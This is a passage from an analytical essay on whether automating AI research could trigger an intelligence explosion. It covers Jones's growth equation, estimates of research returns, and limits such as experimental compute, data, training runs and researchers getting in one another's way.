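For f = 0.1 and s = 1,000, the overall speed-up is 9.9. Thorstad first writes that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The calculation supports the weaker claim. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it could not keep increasing unless something removed the bottleneck.

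MIRI guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50. By the same formula, about 2% of the work can't go any faster, compared with 10% in Thorstad's example. Neither number was measured. MIRI also expects intelligent agents to find ways around most bottlenecks. Another commenter on Harris's post suggested that a developer who runs short of data could look for algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. Such substitutions reduce the share of work that can't go faster, but they may not be possible when the missing input is a chip factory that takes years to build.

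The fourth reason is physical limits, which certainly exist. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing them closer together makes them overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth, but thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had brought human intelligence close to the maximum. MIRI makes a similar point with the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still kills anyone nearby. So a limit is reassuring only if it lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow growth long before the laws of physics do, though better software can postpone those shortages.

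Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom depends on the fifth reason. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In every field, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad doubts that such an increase in intelligence even means anything.

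He is right that nobody should equate transistors with intelligence, but whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, at any level. If a program gains 400 points and then another 400, its odds against a fixed opponent go from even to ten to one and then a hundred to one, so they grow exponentially while its rating grows linearly. For an intelligence explosion, the useful scale would be how much faster a better AI finds the next improvement in AI, which neither ratings nor transistor counts measure. This objection is therefore partly conceptual, and once everyone agrees on a scale, the remaining question is again quantitative.

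Thorstad's paper has prompted several defences of a more modest claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could still change AI's capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a lecture at Syracuse University, Kirk-Giannini (2026) went further, defending both a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis and presenting a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. The modest version requires much less evidence than Bostrom's scenario of infinite growth within 18 months, and Thorstad's objections weaken it much less.

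### Intelligence, its surroundings and the "self"

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could have it, but François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, does not. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child raised in the wild never learns to speak. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output.

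Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. MIRI replied that someone who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely will still give tails a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so the chance of tails after a thousand heads is about one in a thousand. The rule does well with any biased coin and loses very little with a fair one. The theorem is true but irrelevant here, because the real world is full of patterns and a method can be far more general than its rivals without working in every conceivable world.

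Chollet's argument from environment is better. MIRI agreed that a mind needs some experience to master a new problem, but objected that Chollet had not shown that it needs a lot. It cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go after three days of practice. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which it can't do for a laboratory or an election. How much experience AI needs and how fast it can get it are empirical questions that can't be settled by defining intelligence.

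Chollet's last argument was that civilisation already improves itself, with better tools helping to make better tools, yet progress is only linear. He thought physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. MIRI answered that the growth of the world economy disproves the general claim, but it broadly agreed about recent science and blamed human bureaucracy. AI systems doing research might avoid a slowdown caused by bureaucracy, but they would still face one caused by discoveries getting harder.

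Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If it is only a model and its copies, the copies tend to settle on the same ideas because they all come from the same training, and without fresh input the loop resembles a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. Something outside the loop has to indicate which changes are improvements. Salvaggio describes a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed to recognise when an approach wasn't working and they should start again.

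That study tested existing agents, so it can't show that later ones will fail in the same way. The loop also doesn't have to be closed to outside information. An AI company gets new information from its experiments, customers and staff. If the "self" in self-improvement includes all of these, Salvaggio's loudspeaker problem largely disappears, but the loop can run only as fast as the information arrives.

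## The mathematics of the feedback loop

The dispute between Thorstad and his critics was ultimately about whether AI would add research effort faster than research gets harder. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological growth that can be used to compare these two rates, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### One equation, three outcomes

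Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research effort that goes into raising it. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

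growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

More research effort R raises the growth rate of efficiency A, and past progress lowers it. If A doubles, R^λ must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the growth rate constant, so R must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so this factor is 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires 1.59 times as much research effort if r = 1.5, and 2.7 times as much if r = 0.7.

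While people do the research, a company gets the extra effort by hiring. After full automation, if doubling efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort (R) grows in proportion to A. The break-even value of r is therefore 1. Efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, at a rising rate when r is above 1, and at a falling rate when r is below 1.

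Putting R = A into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). If efficiency is tripling every year when automation is completed, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after about 4.1 years. With r = 0.7 and the same λ, β is about 0.86 and each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 16%. The table shows both cases, and one with a constant growth rate, from the same starting point.

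| r (illustrative) | Efficiency after 2 years | Efficiency after 4 years | Pace after 4 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 times | 19 times | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 9 times | 81 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 18 times | About 38,000 times | 8 times |

Even the fading loop makes AI 19 times as efficient in four years, without new chips or human researchers. That gain might be enough to bring AI to a dangerous level if it was already close when automation was completed.

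### How to get a tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the same equation to estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the pace by 31% and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent improvements in training efficiency. A tenfold pace needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

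4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Their r is about 1.4, slightly lower than the 1.5 in the illustration that took 4.1 years. The sign of λ − β decides whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the size of that difference and on the initial growth rate. Here the difference is 0.39 instead of 0.2, and efficiency initially grows more than sixfold a year instead of threefold.

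A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Jones's λ is normally at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 while keeping Chan and colleagues' r lengthens the estimate from 17 months to about 23. The estimate also assumes that r stays the same while efficiency rises several hundredfold, that research labour grows in proportion to A, and that neither compute nor data runs short.

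The values of λ and β are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the growth of software efficiency in three fields with the number of papers published in each, a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, the only field whose 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

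Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume a constant rate.

Their second method used OpenAI's own growth from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while training efficiency in the field grew by 1.1. Weighting compute at two-thirds and staff at one-third puts the growth of research inputs at about 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or just under 1. (If automation multiplied the researchers but left experimental compute fixed, Ho and Whitfill would cut all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1.)

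A also stands for two different quantities. The size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, but the published estimates of r use training efficiency. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that past estimates of r may be too high because compute was growing quickly at the same time and may account for some of the progress. The estimates may instead be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining.

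### Whether the loop already sustains itself

No company had fully automated its research by December 2026, so the 1.5 years had not begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself with people still in it. They follow a small improvement all the way round:

(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

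Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If the product of the factors is above 1, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1% after one pass through the loop.

The first factor is r again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

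The third factor is estimated using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models score about 6.5 points higher for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does. The factor is then 6.5, on a scale where one ECI point counts as one logarithmic unit of capability.

The middle factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point requires about 15% more efficiency, which at r = 1 requires about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if a one-point better model increases research effort by at least that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

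Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, a little under 0.6. For the product to reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold.

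The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from employees' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and covered people's tasks, but labour is only one part of research effort. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling, the top of that range, would be only about 4% per point over 16 points.

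The value of 1 for r is nearly as uncertain, and an error here could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which 9% would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort were also growing tenfold a year, r would return to 1.

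An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had each added 4% to research effort, the last eight would have had to add 14% each, almost the threshold, to make the total fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration makes it unlikely that progress was sustaining itself over that whole period, but it is much weaker evidence about the newest models.

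### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy. A single score like the ECI does not separate the two. The condition for acceleration depends only on narrow capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, gains in efficiency must keep raising it at about the same rate as before. They might not if, for example, developers had endless automatically checked programming problems but too little data on how to run a hospital.

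Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover whatever is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and programming, and they think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because hacking is easy to verify and a source of power. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which could let broad capability catch up quickly.

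The same unevenness can occur within AI research. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that each use half the compute, overall efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the improvable part has improved.

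### More copies and better copies

In Jones's equation, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If so, Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity with a long list of research tasks, all of which have to be done.

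AI can improve in capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Unlike in ordinary usage, efficiency here includes doing the same task to a higher standard. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed stock of chips supplies the same amount of AI labour, which has to be spread over more and more tasks.

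Each requirement has its own version of r, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates and divides their logarithmic growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at AI companies, 0.86. The result, 1.07, means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the feedback loop going.

Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes just under half of that growth to better software. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to people.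 These figures give a return for capability of 3.45, well above the threshold for an explosion.

That second number depends on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard for AI. Epoch AI's office tests suggest otherwise, because models lacked the judgement to do fairly short jobs, such as designing a chart. If AI research includes many such tasks, the time horizon overstates how much of that research AI can do.

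Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely published estimates differ. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. AI companies could presumably supply much better figures for this rate.

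In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, and acceleration continues if that share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, require research to be fully automated. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training limits their progress.

### How long each round takes

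All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a model before it can do research. Ord calls the time that one cycle of the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it greatly affects whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

If every round takes six months, there are ten rounds in five years. Each round can multiply capability by a huge number, but the result after ten finite steps is still finite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than, say, a day. For capability to reach infinity by a given date, infinitely many rounds must fit before that date, so their length has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, because they add up to two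 years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their total grows without limit.

Ord proves that such a model has a finite-time singularity exactly when the rounds have a finite total length and capability grows without limit over the infinite series of rounds. Large gains in each round therefore can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly, but even small and dwindling gains can if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

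In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI does the research that doubles computing speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computing speed would reach infinity after four years. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real generation time can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

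Even if generation time has a minimum, growth can be faster than exponential for a while, and Ord now regards this as the default. In one scenario he finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at human speed. The growth rate then rises as automation shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, until it levels off as improvements run out.

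This also casts doubt on Chan and colleagues' estimate. At ten times the starting pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. Developers would have to either improve models without retraining them from scratch or fit about six doublings into each new generation. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model and training with less compute as possible ways around this, but say it is unclear how far either can be taken.

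In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) found a similar speed limit with a different model. The model uses a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how much of an improvement feeds back into research with how much harder research has become. When this number is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Extra compute or staff can speed up progress, but the extra gains can't multiply by more than this number in each cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gains can double at most every six months.

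In Burtsev's model, several companies can also cross the threshold together when none crosses it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement at one of two companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at its rival. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but across both companies each improvement would lead to further improvements 1.1 times as large. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

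Detecting an explosion early would be hard. Burtsev notes that a loop can be self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, and that rapid progress can come from increased spending alone. Ord adds that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude one. The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI's reliability reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though it has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has this weakness.

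### Loops through chips and the economy

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, but better AI can also help to design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these loops together. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if the software loop alone is too weak. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads to them fast enough. By Ord's argument, the equations would stop describing the real economy before the singularity, but they could still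 be right about a period of very rapid growth.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to extend their own condition. The core software loop contributes a little under 0.6 on their rough figures, so the economic loops would have to contribute a little over 0.4 to meet the extended condition. In the simplest economic loop, capability raises revenue, which pays for more training compute, which raises capability again. Since capability responds to training compute with an elasticity of 6.5, this loop alone would contribute enough if each ECI point raised the money available for compute by about 6% and compute grew in proportion to that money.

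AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which makes six per cent sound modest, but part of that growth comes from more people adopting existing models. The companies also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, which depends on expectations. Cunningham and colleagues have no good estimate of how much a better model adds to revenue or investment. The link looks weak so far for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

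Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than results of a calculation, but their order makes sense because building another factory of the same design requires few new ideas. Diminishing returns to research therefore matter less for chip production, although that loop is also much slower.

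## What could stall the loop

An r above 1 makes AI progress accelerate only if research effort grows with the AI workforce. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers might still have the same chips to test their ideas on, the same human writing to train on and the same three-month training runs to wait for. Its AI might also soon run out of improvements it can make.

### Compute for experiments

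Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. AI researchers and experimental compute would be substitutes if more thought could reduce the number of experiments needed, for example by picking out the most promising ones. They would be complements if every idea needed a large test.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If research labour L and compute K have equal weight, effective research effort is

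F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour rises to 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is ½, it nearly doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A company that wants the most research for its money responds by using more compute per employee, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

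But a researcher at a leading company may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest one, and those models kept growing. So Whitfill and Wu also measured compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as expected if researchers can't do without them. On this measure, they estimated σ at about zero, which means extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

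Neither number is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine times training compute for the same company and year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also puts the same numbers on both sides of the second equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong".

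Even if the second version is right, AI might get around the ceiling by learning to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs, though Chan and colleagues note that small runs may reveal little about the largest models. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the same chips yielded more and more useful experiments.

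### Compute for training

Better algorithms might also need more chips before they show any benefit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of that gain by undoing a small modern model's improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

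The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 compute levels, added a published estimate for one other change, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains in bigger models.

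If this is right, much of the progress credited to better algorithms came from growing compute, and past estimates of r are too high for a world in which the number of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing.

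The experiments used models of at most 29 million weights, so the results for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in the records of past models and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues accept Gundlach and colleagues' findings but explain them differently. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing and such algorithms were rewarded. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed stock of chips, but an AI that had to improve itself on such a stock would look for those.

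The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives this reply some support. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in about two years (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). Part of that gain came from software that uses the chips better rather than from new ideas about learning. Still, a 32-fold speedup on a small model suggests that people can find large improvements at a fixed scale when they try.

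### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. How much this matters depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. Ho and colleagues argue that most of it lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text would be manageable. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages and better training tasks. If Millidge is right, an AI that only invented better algorithms would be working on the smaller source of progress, and it would also have to produce good data to keep the loop going.

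AI can already do some of its learning from its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text probably gives a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to keep adding new training tasks, with AI helping to design them. AI research suits this approach better than most fields because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. A shortage of human data is therefore more likely to stop the gains from spreading to other fields than to stop AI from getting better at AI research.

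### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to any research task that AI can't do. If the steps of a project have to follow one another and AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work (p = 0.9), the overall speed-up cannot exceed ten, and AI that works ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 5.3. Beyond a certain point, automating more of the remaining work helps much more than speeding up the work AI already does.

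The share p is a share of time, and people often use the wrong number for it. AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that doesn't make p equal to 0.8, because researchers also spend time choosing problems, waiting for results and arguing about what they mean. AI can also add to the slow part of the work if somebody has to check everything it produces.

The formula gives too low a ceiling when p keeps rising. If the human share of the work halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40, so there is no fixed limit. This is why Tadepalli's model lets the human share shrink as AI improves instead of fixing it at the start. The formula also assumes the slow steps are unavoidable, but a company might redesign the project to need fewer of them.

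The outcome therefore depends on whether some tasks will stay hard to automate for a long time, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which ones would or how much they would slow research. Learning on the job may be one such task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. An employee who spends six months on a project learns a lot that nobody wrote down. If AI can't do that, people may have to stay involved in long projects even after AI has mastered every short task.

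### Steps that take time

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers are available. The clearest example is a training run that lasts three months or more. Nobody has measured how far developers could avoid such runs by improving existing models instead.

Research also has to be divided among the researchers. Twice as many factories can always make twice as many cars, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Jones's equation allows for some duplication but still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

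Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as tools for dividing and combining work improve. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard prediction of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology it works on, the explosion is delayed. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

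AI should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and results without years of training. But copies also think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up work within days but also duplicated a lot of it. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly predicts that adding compute and agents to a problem will bring more loss and repetition. Trammell is less pessimistic and still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion.

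### Running out of easy improvements

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but short. It soon strips the lower branches, and then only people can reach what is left. If h and a stand for the human and AI effort so far, each weighted by how quickly it finds apples, the share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

where λ (lambda, with a different meaning from the one in Jones's equation) is the share within the robot's reach. If λ is 0.6 and nobody else picks, the robot leaves 40% of the apples however long it works. A second robot of the same height finds nothing, which is why an agent that is worth a week of a professional's time isn't worth two weeks if a company runs it twice.

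On this view, each new model brings a one-time jump in progress instead of a lasting increase in speed, because it uses up the improvements it is able to find. The loop can still sustain itself if those improvements make the next model capable enough to find even more new ones than the last model did. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's ability, which nobody can count in advance.

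METR (2026) tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun. Its researchers interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement in training speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. They then let AI agents work alone from a record set in March 2026, spending more than $10,000 in all on chips and tokens. The agents were cheaper than people at first, but their progress flattened, and people became the better value at a budget between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. At $3,000, a human contributor would have made training a little over 1% faster. The test did not cover people and AI working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

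Newer models get further, though. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which ran 18 models on a related contest, reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap it measures, against 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also kept improving its result well after the first day. METR (2026) has suggested more generally that new models reach some scores that older ones could hardly have reached however much was spent on them. So there is good evidence that a given model runs out of easy improvements, but much less evidence that successive models do.

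### How far short the loop might fall

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam combines several of these limits into a case against an explosion. He calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures give a product of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold, which implies that the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. Most of a gap this size could come from one uncertain input, the gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey, the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger by the same calculation.

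Naam also argues that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace, because each advance is harder than the last. This would explain how AI could do a rapidly growing share of the research while progress stayed on trend. In September he saw no sign of acceleration, but according to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November, with substantial uncertainty, that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled over the past year, mostly because of AI. A doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since Anthropic's other resources were growing too. Naam expects very rapid progress in any case, and says he could well be wrong.

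### Which limits have the best evidence

The table lists the limits by strength of evidence, strongest first. A limit near the bottom could still be the one that stops the loop.

| Limit | Evidence so far | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy improvements run out | Direct tests of AI agents, mostly on one small training problem | Repeat METR's test with each new model, on several problems that no model has trained on |
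| Training compute | Controlled experiments on very small models | Measure the gain from each algorithm at many scales, including algorithms designed for a fixed stock of chips |
| Data | A projection for human text, and substitutes that work where a computer can check answers | Train otherwise identical models with and without extra checkable tasks, then compare them on open-ended work |
| Experimental compute | 27 observations that give opposite answers | Give research teams random amounts of labour and compute |
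| Tasks that resist automation | Many examples of weak spots, but no measure of how much they delay research | Have successive models run whole research projects, and time the steps that people still have to do |
| Time and coordination | The known length of training runs, and theory | Give ever larger teams of agents the same problem and the same deadline, as Trammell proposes |

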